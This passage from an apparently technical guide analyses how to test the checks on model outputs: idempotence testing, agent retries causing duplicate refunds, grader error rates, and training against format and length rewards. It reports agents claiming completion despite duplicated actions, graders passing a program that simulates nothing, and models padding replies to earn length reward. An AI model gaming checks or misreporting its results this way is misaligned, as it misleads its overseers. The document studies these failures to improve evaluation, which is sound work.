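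Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran a more extreme experiment in *Mutation Without Variation*, asking models to change small programs 300 times in a row. Each change was supposed to produce a variant, but in 87 percent of the sequences, more than 93 percent of the changes led to a structure that had already appeared. A conventional program that made random changes did not get stuck in this way, so the language of the programs did offer alternatives. Gurkan and colleagues didn't test what the programs did. Their results suggest that a model may return to a form because it often writes that form, so the return is poor evidence that the form is correct.

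### Running a script twice

When a model writes a script, the developer can also test whether the script itself is idempotent by running it twice and comparing the state of the computer after each run. Asking the model to revise the script or write it again doesn't test this.

Suppose a model has to turn on backups by adding a line to a settings file. It might write:

```bash
echo "backup=on" >> settings.conf
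```

A second run adds the line again. A safer script first checks whether the line is there:

```bash
grep -qx "backup=on" settings.conf || echo "backup=on" >> settings.conf
```

Both scripts are valid and give the same result on the first run if the line is missing. The difference shows only on a second run or a careful reading. Deploying a generated cloud configuration in an empty account also misses such differences, because it tests only a first run.

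In 2013, Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code*, described a systematic way to do this. They tested scripts for Chef, a tool that installs and configures software on servers. Chef runs its scripts repeatedly to correct any unwanted changes, so a script that isn't idempotent can do damage. People wrote these scripts, but the method works equally well for scripts written by a model:

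1. Start a clean, isolated copy of an operating system.
2. Run the script and record the state before and after each task. The record covers such things as installed packages, running services, open ports, users, and the contents and permissions of files.
3. Run the script again. In other test cases, stop it partway through and restart it from the beginning.
4. Flag a task if it succeeds once but later fails, or if a repeat makes a change that conflicts with the earlier state.

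The last step allows for changes still in progress. If a database is starting up after the first run and ready after the second, the two states don't conflict.

The team ran 3,671 test cases on 298 packages of scripts and found non-idempotent tasks in 92 of the packages. The team chose popular packages with a mix of task types, and some were different versions of the same package, so the result isn't an estimate for scripts in general. Hanappi (2016) later tested scripts for Puppet, a similar tool, and found all the known faults in one set and some new ones in another.

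Idempotence depends on errors as well as the final state. The command `mv X Y` renames a file from X to Y. A second run fails because X no longer exists, even though the system is already in the right state.

Running a whole script twice can also miss a fault. A script that installed the web server Tomcat passed 21 of its 23 test cases, including the one that restarted the script after its last task. It failed only when the restart came after task 21 or 22. Task 21 had given a file to the administrator's account, and on the second run task 16 tried to overwrite that file from an ordinary account. If the first run continued past task 22, the script created another file that made it skip task 16 on the second run. A power cut just after task 21 or 22 would therefore have left the server with a broken installation.

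Testing each task separately can arguably cause false alarms. In one script, a task set the time zone to "UTC" and the next changed it to "Etc/UTC", which is another name for the same zone. The two tasks overwrote each other's setting on every run, so the test flagged both, even though the whole script always ended in the same state. The repeated changes waste time, but whether they count as a fault depends on what the developer needs.

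The test also misses any effect it doesn't record. If a script sends an email, comparing the server's files after each run won't show that the customer received it twice.

### Actions that an agent repeats

Agents that send emails, make payments or place orders can repeat an action by retrying a request. Suppose a shop lets an agent pay refunds. The agent sends a request to refund a kettle, and the connection times out. The payment service may never have received the request, or it may have paid the refund but its confirmation didn't arrive. If the agent sends the request again, the customer may be refunded twice.

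*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The test system injected faults and kept a ledger of every action that took effect. The ledger is necessary because the final state can hide a duplicate action. If an agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, the balance is correct, but the ledger records both charges.

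Six of the nine models were frontier models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. How often they duplicated an action depended heavily on the fault:

| What happened | What the agent saw | Share of runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the confirmation got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The action succeeded, but the service reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| The request was still on its way and took effect later | Timeout | 56% |
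| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

The strong models usually checked whether an action had taken effect before trying it again, which works in the first case. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18 percent of those runs. Checking fails in the third case because the agent checks too early. It finds no refund and sends a second request, and then the first refund arrives.

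Li proves that better reasoning can't fully solve this. When the agent sees a timeout and then finds no refund, the request may have been lost, or it may be due to arrive in an hour. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must at some point send it again. If it does so within the hour, it will also resend a request that was only delayed, because it has seen the same things in both cases, and the customer will get two refunds. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long, or if it gives up and asks a person.

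The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with its request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li added key support to every action that wasn't already idempotent, the overall duplicate rate for four models fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent no key the first time or had changed it for the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1".

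Duplicates had to be identified from the ledger, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs that contained one. These figures may also understate how often models duplicate actions, since every instruction asked for each action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, the duplicate rate across six models rose from 12 to 22 percent on faults that the agent could have resolved by checking.

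### Separating the model's faults from the tool's

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, report a much higher duplicate rate for lost confirmations, the fault that Li's frontier models handled almost perfectly. Their benchmark has 36 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database, and they used 12 for the final test. Each run with a fault had a matching run without one, to separate failures to recover from failures to do the task. Two small Llama models completed 83.5 percent of the fault-free runs and recovered from the fault in 46.7 percent of the tasks they could do. When the system simply retried after an error, it duplicated an action in 53.3 percent of the runs.

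Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse than the small models, with duplicates in 65.6 percent of runs, so the small models aren't the main reason for the difference. In this setup, the software around the model automatically resent a failed request up to three times, without giving the model a chance to check first. Li found the same effect after adding automatic retries to an otherwise similar system. With the same models, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent.

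Adding keys to the requests still left duplicates in 45.4 percent of the runs, because only three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognised them. Sah and colleagues then made every service recognise keys and repeated the test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. There were no duplicates, and the recovery rate was 97.2 percent, compared with 33.2 percent when only some services recognised keys. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 came from empty or invalid model replies before any action, which better services can't fix.

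Idempotency keys didn't help when a fault interrupted an action halfway. On the four workflows that allowed this test, the recovery rate with a key on each call was zero. In one workflow, Git (a program that stores versions of code) left behind a lock file that blocked every later attempt. Someone has to repair the half-finished state before a retry can work.

A developer who finds a duplicate can use the logs to work out which part needs fixing:

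| What the logs show | What to fix |
|---|---|
| The model tried again without checking the first attempt | The model or its prompt |
| The model made one call, but the service received two requests | The retry code or the network |
| The second attempt had a different key | Whatever created the key |
| The service carried out the same key twice | The service |

If the logs are inconclusive, the developer can replace the model with a short program that makes exactly the same calls. If the duplicate appears again, it can be explained without the model's choices, although those choices may have made it more likely.

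Running a script twice can also expose faults in both the script and the tool that runs it. Hummer and colleagues tested a Chef script that failed to install the database MongoDB because it hadn't set up the download source properly. The installation should have created a user account, which a later task needed as the owner of a folder. On the first run, Chef created the folder under another account and reported no problem. On the second, it stopped with an error because the intended account didn't exist. Chef should have reported the missing account on the first run, and its developers confirmed the bug.

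Keys can cause errors if the shop builds them from the wrong information. In *UndoBench*, two calls with identical details in the same task get the same key. If a customer returned two identical kettles, the service could treat the second refund as a repeat and not pay it. The shop could avoid this by giving each returned item its own number and building the key from that. The service would then pay each refund only once, even if the agent requested it several times. The key still wouldn't prevent a refund to a customer who had asked for a replacement.

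## Measuring how often the checks are wrong

A developer can find out how many wrong outputs a check accepts in practice by running worthless outputs through it, planting known faults in good outputs, and comparing the check's verdicts with a person's on a random sample. Reading the check's code won't show this. False alarms and misses need separate figures, because a single score can hide the fact that a check almost never rejects anything.

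### Empty, constant and copied outputs

The easiest test is to replace the model with a program that does not attempt the task. One version returns nothing, another copies its input, and a third returns the same valid record for every complaint, with no order date, the product "item", no refund, and the summary "Customer sent a complaint."

| The program returns | Format check | Length check on its own | Idempotence check |
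|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fail | Pass, with 0 words | Pass |
| A copy of its input | Fail | Depends on the complaint | Pass |
| The same valid record | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The constant record passes every check, although it is wrong for nearly every complaint. The shop could catch it without reference answers by flagging any summary that appears for many different complaints.

Some published benchmarks fail this test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. The grader compares the final database with the expected one, so doing nothing passes when the right action is to refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness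 in a later version, τ²-bench, where an agent that did nothing got full marks on 23 of 146 tasks.

### Planted faults

Planting faults in correct records shows which kinds of error the checks can catch. The shop starts with records that an employee has compared with the original complaints and found correct. It then makes one change to each, such as removing a field, changing the order date to 31 February, lengthening the summary to 25 words, or reversing the refund flag. The checks should catch every fault of the first three kinds and will probably miss the fourth. To test for false alarms, the shop makes harmless changes, such as reordering the fields or using another accurate wording.

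Zhang and colleagues tested the τ²-bench grader by altering each task's list of correct actions. They made near-misses by leaving out a step or slightly changing a value, and harmless variants by adding an unnecessary lookup. The grader accepted all the harmless variants. On 33 tasks, it rejected an agent that took no actions, but it accepted at least one near-miss. On those tasks, it caught only 53 percent of the near-misses on average.

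The team also deleted parts of the grader one at a time to see whether its planted faults tested each part. For example, if the shop deletes its 20-word limit, at least one planted record that used to fail should now pass. If none does, the planted faults never tested that limit.

Some planted changes are harmless. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Zhang and colleagues cut the reference scripts short or damaged their output files, which produced 133 altered results. The official tests accepted 44 of them, but 34 of those still met every requirement of the task. The tests therefore missed 10 of 99 wrong results, or about 10 percent, assuming that the 89 rejected results really were wrong. Counting all 44 accepted results as misses would give a miss rate of 33 percent.

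A check can also be less accurate in use than in a controlled trial. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* uses tests such as whether a larger budget ever makes the best plan worse, which should be impossible. In the controlled trial, these tests flagged none of the correct models and caught 56.1 percent of the main planted errors. A cruder method, which flags a model if a drastic change to one number barely moves the result, flagged 54.9 percent of the correct models. In deployment, a language model must first work out what each number in the problem means, and its mistakes cause false alarms. The researchers examined every flagged model that had still produced the right final value and found that only 23.2 percent of those flags pointed to a real defect.

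The overall share of planted faults that a check catches depends on the mix of faults the tester chose. If the shop plants mostly broken fields but the model mostly gets dates wrong, the result will be far too high. To estimate the real rate, the shop needs records exactly as the model wrote them.

### Labelling passes and failures by hand

An employee can compare a random sample of records with the complaints they came from, without seeing the checks' verdicts. The shop should sample passed and rejected records separately. The false alarms are among the rejected records, but the misses are all among those that passed, which few developers think to read.

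In *CAPITU*, Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026) audited the checks in a Portuguese benchmark similar to IFEval. An annotator judged 100 replies, of which the checks had rejected 47 and accepted 53. The annotator agreed with all the acceptances but found that eight of the rejections were false alarms. In five of these, the prompt asked for a bullet list, but the code required a minimum number of items that the prompt didn't mention. In two others, the code counted "nos", a contraction that means "in the", as the pronoun "us".

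The 8 percent figure depends on the mix of replies in the sample, which contained almost as many rejections as passes, so it is not the false alarm rate. Suppose the checks accept 90 percent of all replies. Of 1,000 replies, they would reject 100, about 17 of them wrongly. If all 900 passes were right, the checks would wrongly reject about 17 of 917 right replies, or under 2 percent. The miss rate is also uncertain, since 0 misses out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.5 percent.

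Bonás and colleagues asked only whether each reply followed its instruction. That is enough to find bugs in the code, but the shop also wants to know whether its records are true, so its employees have to read the complaints.

Many audits are too small to establish that a check is reliable. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), 18 of 19 audited checks matched the hand labels exactly, after the researchers fixed one that had mistaken the opening line of a code block for a short title. The remaining check, which looked for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected 3 of 15 replies. Each check had only 15 to 31 labels, and a check that matches 15 out of 15 could still have a true error rate of up to about 18 percent.

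Even a small audit can find a gross error, though. Dong and colleagues found an IFEval prompt that asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but the setting in the code required fewer than six, so the check gave the wrong result for every reply.

The labels can be wrong too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had passed the tests used as a training reward but failed a stricter set. Some programs were wrong, while others had failed because the stricter tests were faulty. As the researchers revised their written rules for telling these apart, the share they judged wrong fell from 68.8 to 47.6 percent. The shop needs written rules as well, for example on whether "kettle" is an acceptable product name when the customer wrote "Brightwell kettle". If two employees label some of the same records, their disagreements will show where the rules are unclear.

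### A thousand complaint records

Suppose employees compare 1,000 of the shop's records with the complaints and find that 100 are wrong. The checks had rejected 30 of the 100 wrong records and 18 of the 900 right ones.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong records | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Right records | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

The checks miss 70 percent of the wrong records and reject 2 percent of the right ones. Of the 48 rejected records, 30 are wrong, or 62.5 percent, compared with 10 percent of all records. A rejection is therefore a good reason to look at the complaint. A pass raises the chance that a record is right only from 90 percent to 882/952, or 92.6 percent.

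People reporting such results often confuse two false alarm rates. The 18 false alarms are 2 percent of the correct records, which is how often the checks reject good work. They are also 37.5 percent of the rejected records, which is roughly the share of an employee's review time spent on records that were fine.

Overall agreement is a poor measure here. The checks agree with the employees on 912 of the 1,000 records, or 91.2 percent, but a check that accepted everything would agree on 90 percent. Zhang and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

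κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.912, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a record with probability 0.952 × 0.900 and both would reject it with probability 0.048 × 0.100, so pₑ is about 0.862. This gives a kappa of about 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and a check that accepts everything scores 0.

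The shop could label only the 48 rejections and a random 100 of the 952 passes, rather than all 1,000 records. If 7 of those 100 are wrong, the best estimate is that about 67 wrong records passed. But a 95 percent interval for 7 out of 100 runs from about 3 to 14 percent, which means between 29 and 133 wrong records among the passes. The checks could therefore be catching from 18 to 51 percent of the wrong records. Labelling more passes would narrow this range.

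### How the base rate changes the figures

The base rate is the share of all records that are wrong. Let b be the base rate, d the share of wrong records that the checks reject, and a the share of right records that they reject. Then

P(wrong | rejected) = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × a)

P(right | passed) = (1 − b) × (1 − a) / ((1 − b) × (1 − a) + b × (1 − d))

With d = 0.30 and a = 0.02, as in the example, the results are:

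| Records that are wrong | Rejected records that are wrong | Passed records that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.2% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 44.1% | 96.4% |
| 10% | 62.5% | 92.6% |
| 30% | 86.5% | 76.6% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 58.3% |

The same checks produce mostly false alarms when 1 percent of the records are wrong, and very few false alarms when half are wrong. The checks contribute almost nothing to the high figures at the top of the last column, because when 1 percent of the records are wrong, 99 percent are already right before anyone runs a check.

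A rejection multiplies the odds that a record is wrong by d/a, which is 15, while a pass multiplies the odds that it is right by (1 − a)/(1 − d), which is only 1.4. To make a pass more informative, the shop has to raise d, because removing every false alarm would raise that second factor only to 1.43.

These multipliers stay the same only if d and a do, and a new model may change both. Suppose the shop switches to a model that no longer makes the 30 errors the checks can catch but still makes the other 70. The records have improved, but every rejection is now a false alarm. The shop should measure the rates again after any major change.

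Between audits, the shop can watch the share of records that fail. Terragni recommends this for metamorphic tests, which a team can rerun whenever the model or the prompt changes. If the shop's rejection rate rises from 4.8 to 8 percent and the old values of d and a still hold, the formula from the idempotence check gives the share of wrong records as (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.30 − 0.02), or about 21 percent. A new bug in the checks could also explain the rise, so someone should read a few of the rejected records first.

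### Checks that miss the same faults

If two checks each catch 30 percent of the wrong records, and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent. The shop is unlikely to get this benefit from another format or length rule. If the 70 wrong records that passed all contain false but well-formed values, a second schema validator would catch none of them, and it could add false alarms. If it rejected another 18 right records, only 30 of 66 rejections would be correct, or 45 percent instead of 62.5 percent.

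Just and Schweiggert, in *Automating Unit and Integration Testing with Partial Oracles*, measured this overlap in conventional software. They planted 1,977 small faults, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, in part of an image compression program. As checks, they used five metamorphic relations, such as the rule that turning the input image on its side should turn the output in the same way.

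| Checks used | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Best single check | 91.0% | 178 |
| Best two | 95.6% | 88 |
| All five | 96.4% | 71 |

All five checks missed the same 71 faults. If their misses had been independent, the best two together would have missed about 19 faults, and all five would have missed fewer than one. The scores are also high partly because roughly 40 percent of the planted faults crashed the program and needed no special check.

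Combining checks worked much better on another 206 faults, which affected how the program's parts fitted together. The best single check caught 73.3 percent of them and the best two caught 93.7 percent, about what we would expect if the checks missed faults independently. So the number of checks matters less than whether they miss different faults. Just and Schweiggert suggest ranking checks by the faults they find and combining only the best.

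The shop needs a check that uses the complaint, such as one requiring the order date to appear in it. This would catch many invented dates, but it would miss the kettle error because the customer mentions 9 February as the delivery date.

### Adding checks to a JSON verifier

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested verifiers by fuzzing, or feeding a program many odd or faulty inputs to see how it responds. One experiment used 500 JSON tool calls, all of them wrong, such as requests to send an email or schedule an event. The first verifier checked only for the required fields, and Ray then added stricter checks one at a time.

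| Check added | Wrong calls still accepted | Does it need the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 (87.4%) | No |
| Tool name is right | 374 (74.8%) | Yes |
| Argument values are right | 187 (37.4%) | Mostly |
| No extra fields | 124 (24.8%) | No |
| No duplicate fields | 62 (12.4%) | No |
| Reply is exactly one JSON object | 0 (0%) | No |

The second step is the first that requires the right answer. Without it, code can check whether a tool exists but not whether it is the right tool for the request. Code also can't check whether most argument values are right, although a simple rule could catch an impossible one. The last step, however, is a format check, since it only rejects replies with other text around the record.

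The two steps that compare the call with the right answer removed 250 of the 437 accepted calls, and the three later format steps removed the other 187. If each call had only one fault, a verifier with all the format checks but no right answer to compare against would still accept about half of the 500 calls. That estimate depends on Ray's choice of faults and isn't a prediction for real models.

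The set contained no correct calls, so a program that rejected everything would also have scored zero. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many false alarms the stricter checks would cause. This matters for the last 62 calls, because a reply with surrounding text may be usable if other code strips that text first.

Ray also ran 80 faulty calls through jsonschema, an existing validator, and it accepted none. All 80 had failed to parse, so the test didn't measure how well the validator applies a schema. A separate test on maths answers was more informative because it included both right and wrong answers. The open-source checker math-verify accepted all 40 right answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. In those 10, the right number appeared in the reply but wasn't marked as the final answer.

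### Metamorphic tests on language models

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* is the largest study of metamorphic relations covered here. It applied 36 relations to three language models in about 560,000 tests. The tasks were answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text. In a typical test, a program misspelt a word or paraphrased a sentence, and the answer was supposed to stay the same.

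On average, the models broke a relation in 18 percent of the tests. The rate ranged from almost 0 to 80 percent, depending on the relation. Because the inputs came from labelled datasets, the team could also compare each model's first answer with its label:

| | First answer matched its label | First answer did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

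The 11 percent is the share of all tests in which the labels missed a failure, and these cases make up about half of the broken relations. The paper's introduction can be read as giving a share of failures instead. The labels missed these cases partly because the team compared only the first answer with the labels. Where the answer should have stayed the same, the label would also have applied to the second answer.

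In the table, a relation broke in about 27 percent of the tests with a wrong first answer (10 of 37) and 17 percent of those with a right one (11 of 64). A broken relation was therefore only a weak sign that the first answer was wrong, although the second answer may have been wrong instead. Some labels were also too narrow. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, but if a dataset has one label per question, only one of these counts as correct.

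As the first section mentioned, the team judged 62 percent of the violations it inspected to be real faults. The paper gives the number inspected as both 937 and 967. The plan was to sample three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, for at most 972, so 967 fits better. This plan gave rare and common violations equal weight, so 62 percent isn't an estimate of the share of real faults among all violations. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) add in *LLMORPH* that the share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 percent, depending on the relation and the task.

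Rerunning every failed test nine more times didn't separate real faults from false alarms. Among the inspected failures, 21 percent of real faults and 23 percent of false alarms failed all ten times. If a paraphrase has changed the meaning of a question, the model can correctly give an answer that differs from the original one on every run. An idempotence check has a similar weakness, because a model may make the same unnecessary edit on every run.

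None of the 36 relations tested idempotence, because the second input was always derived from the original input rather than the model's output. In the closest relation, the model received the same input twice, and its answers still differed in 10 percent of the tests. The relation that changed the input's capitalisation also failed in 10 percent of tests, so it may have detected little beyond the models' ordinary variation.

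The 62 percent is therefore a poor guide to how often a failed idempotence check indicates a real fault. The most common cause of false alarms in the study was a bad change to the input. An idempotence check makes no such change, and its false alarms come mainly from over-correction. In both cases, it is hard to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. The study also used models much older than current ones, including a 2023 version of GPT-4. The finding most likely to carry over is that a relation often holds even when the answer is wrong, as it would if the shop's model copied the wrong date from one record to the next.

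### Faults first blamed on the model

When a strong model fails a check, developers may blame the model too quickly. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, had agents repair old scientific software and write engineering programs such as circuit simulators. The researchers found 28 defects in their own grading programs and data. Of these, 24 caused correct work to be rejected and 2 caused wrong work to be accepted. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

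These graders are more complex than format or length checks, but the same methods work for finding defects in both. The team solved each task using the method it had told the agents to use, and found four error limits that this method couldn't meet. The equivalent for the shop is to have an employee write records by hand and run them through the checks.

Identical failures were another clue that a check was wrong. Three models produced the same currency figures, all different from the reference, because the reference used a scale factor that the instructions never mentioned. If three models all leave the date empty for the toaster complaint and the schema rejects all three records, the shop should suspect the schema. Agreement isn't proof, since models can make the same mistake. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* warns that five training runs with the same wrong convention look just like a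 faulty test.

One of the two defects that let wrong work pass was a 90 percent pass mark, which gave full marks for 12 correct circuits out of 13 even when the grader had proved the last one wrong. The other was in a fluid flow simulation task, where the grader accepted an error measure reported by the submitted program without recomputing it. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could pass by evaluating formulas printed in the instructions and reporting that measure as zero. A length check that relied on the model's own word count would have the same flaw.

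The ratio of 24 to 2 doesn't show that graders are usually too strict, because Liu and colleagues had a reason to investigate when a good model failed, but a wrong program that passes attracts no attention. Zhang and colleagues looked for both kinds of error, using a language model to read the grading code for 82 tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. A second model then tried to refute each suspected defect. Of the 158 it could not refute, 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Most of these remain unconfirmed, but running counterexamples confirmed at least one defect in 27 of the 82 tasks.

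One of the lenient graders compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to. It gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". The shop could miss similar errors if it only compared the number of refund requests in its records with the number in the complaints. If one request was missed and another complaint was wrongly flagged as a request, the totals would still match.

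## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to pass

When its checks reject a record, the shop can regenerate it until it passes, or use the checks as a reward for training the model. Both make more records pass, but the share of correct records can rise, stay the same or fall.

### Retries with equal error rates

In the sample of 1,000 records, the checks passed 70 wrong records and 882 right ones and rejected the other 48. Suppose the shop regenerates those 48 with the original prompt, and every complaint has the same error rates. On average, the results would be:

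| Attempt | Records generated | Passed but wrong | Passed and right | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 70 | 882 | 48 |
| 2 | 48 | 3.4 | 42.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

In each row, 70/952 of the passing records are wrong, or 7.4 percent, so the total has the same share however many rows the shop adds. The algebra gives the same answer. Each attempt has a 0.07 probability of producing a wrong record that passes and a 0.048 probability of leading to another attempt, so the final share of errors is

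0.07 × (1 + 0.048 + 0.048² + …) = 0.07 / (1 − 0.048) = 0.074

Throwing the 48 rejected records away would also leave 7.4 percent errors. Retries only give the shop 1,000 records to use instead of 952.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that no number of retries will let a weak model catch up with a strong one if the strong model is right more often on its first attempt than the weak model is among its passing outputs. With these checks, the shop's model can't get above 92.6 percent, so a model that gets 95 percent of records right on the first attempt will always beat it. The team tested this on short programming tasks, using a benchmark's standard tests to accept programs and a larger set of tests to find the misses. The weaker models also had more misses among their passing programs, which further lowered the accuracy they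 could reach.

### Retries on hard inputs

Real complaints vary in difficulty, which makes retries worse. Suppose the schema wrongly requires a date, and all 18 false alarms in the sample came from complaints that don't give one, like the toaster complaint. The correct record for these complaints can never pass. If the shop keeps retrying, the model will eventually invent a date, and that record will pass.

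Retrying then replaces the 18 correct records that the checks rejected with 18 wrong ones that pass. The checks also rejected 30 wrong records, all from ordinary complaints, and about 2 of their replacements will be wrong. Together with the 70 wrong records that passed at the first attempt, this makes about 90 wrong records in the final 1,000, or 9.0 percent. The shop would have done better to stop after one attempt and give the 48 rejected records to an employee.

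In the programming tests, the share of misses also rose with the number of attempts, because tasks that needed many attempts tended to be harder. Stroebl and colleagues counted each right program as a gain of 1 and each miss as a loss of 0 to 8. The best maximum number of attempts was often below 10, even when computing was free. For a weak model, it could be zero if the loss from a miss was larger than the gain from a right program. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, but the argument applies to any check that misses errors.

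An ordinary record that passes is worth accepting unless a wrong record costs the shop more than 12.6 times what a right one is worth (882/70). For the complaints without a date, the record that finally passes is never worth accepting. The shop can't easily tell these two groups apart, but a record that has failed twice is more likely to belong to the second, so a limit of one or two retries is sensible.

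### Showing the model why it failed

The 7.4 percent figure also assumes that the model doesn't know why its record failed. If the shop includes the rejection message in the next prompt, the second attempt has different error rates from the first. Suppose every revised record passes, and a share e of the 48 revisions are wrong. The final share of errors is then

(70 + 48e) / 1,000

The error rate is 7.0 percent if all the revisions are right and 11.8 percent if they are all wrong. Even perfect revisions barely improve on blind retries, because the model gets no message about the 70 wrong records that passed.

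Whether an error message helps depends on the fault. "The summary has 25 words; the limit is 20" shows exactly what to repair, although the model may cut an important fact to meet the limit. "The order date must be a string" is harmful if the customer gave no date, because it pushes the model to invent one, much as some models made up missing values in the cloud configuration experiment.

An error message about two fields can lead the model to change the wrong one. Under the earlier rule linking the refund flag to the word "refund", a correct record fails if its summary says "wants the money back". The model can add the word, which is right, or change the flag to false, which is wrong, and the record passes either way. The shop can reduce this risk by giving the model the complaint again along with the error message and comparing the fields before and after the revision. A change to a field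 that the model wasn't asked to correct is a good reason for an employee to check the record.

### Training on format and length

Retries leave the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts it so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every response gets the same reward, the group provides no training signal.

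Developers normally train models on mathematics by rewarding answers that match a reference. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, removed the reference answers. They gave a format reward of 1 if a mathematics library could parse the final answer, and a length reward that was highest for responses of moderate length. Let x be the response's length as a fraction of the maximum, and let p be the preferred fraction, normally 0.5. The length reward is

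- 1 − (1 − x/p)² if x is at most p
- 1 − 2 × ((x − p)/(1 − p))² if x is greater than p

If the format is right, the total is 1 plus the length reward. If it is wrong, the total is the length reward or zero, whichever is lower. Assuming the maximum is the 3,072-token limit used in training, this gives:

| Response length | Total reward, right format | Total reward, wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| 768 tokens | 1.75 | 0 |
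| 1,536 tokens | 2 | 0 |
| 2,304 tokens | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3,072 tokens | 0 | −1 |

A wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one if both parse and the responses are equally long. Even so, the trained models did about as well as models trained on true answers. These are average scores, in percent, on three sets of competition and textbook problems:

| Model | Before training | Format only | Format and length | True answers |
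|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 |

The 3.8-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weaker evidence than it looks because one of the three test sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average. The model trained on format and length solved 10 of them and the one trained on true answers solved 8, a difference that accounts for 2.2 of the 3.8 points. The 40.0 percent on AIME 2024 (12 of 30 problems) highlighted in the paper's abstract came from a different run, which was trained on another dataset and averaged 55.7. The two rewards performed similarly on these tests, but the results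 don't show that rewarding format and length works better.

The shape of the length reward affected how long responses became. When Xin and colleagues used a reward from earlier work that kept rising with length, responses grew until 52.9 percent of them were cut off at the length limit. When they set p to 0.1, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy fell after an initial rise. Even with the normal setting, the model sometimes repeated phrases, apparently to reach the preferred length.

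### Why this training can work

Xin and colleagues argue that training on format and length brings out ability the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.0 percent of the MATH500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, but only 50.8 percent in a single attempt. Training raised the single-attempt score to 76.8 percent and left the 64-attempt score almost unchanged at 94.4 percent. Xin and colleagues expect little benefit for a model that lacks this ability.

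A less flattering explanation is that training mainly teaches a model to present its answers in the form the test expects. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had reported scores for the untrained models well below the official or standardised ones. Better prompts, settings and answer extraction might have achieved some of the same gains without any training. Their review doesn't cover the format and length experiment, but one of its side experiments allows a rough test of the idea. It measured valid format and right answers separately on MATH500:

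| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Valid format | Right answer | Right answers among valid ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Trained on format only | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Trained on true answers | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |

The last column is the second figure divided by the first, and assumes that no answer in an invalid format was counted as right. Training on format alone raised accuracy by 8.4 points, but about three-quarters of that gain came from more answers being valid. Training on true answers also made the valid answers noticeably more accurate. The untrained model scored 61.7 percent here and 50.8 percent in the main experiment, which used different generation settings. Part of the large gain reported in the main experiment may therefore depend on those settings.

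Some models improve even when the reward carries no information about the answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured the gain on MATH500:

| Reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 points |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 points |
| Random | 21.4 points |
| Answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

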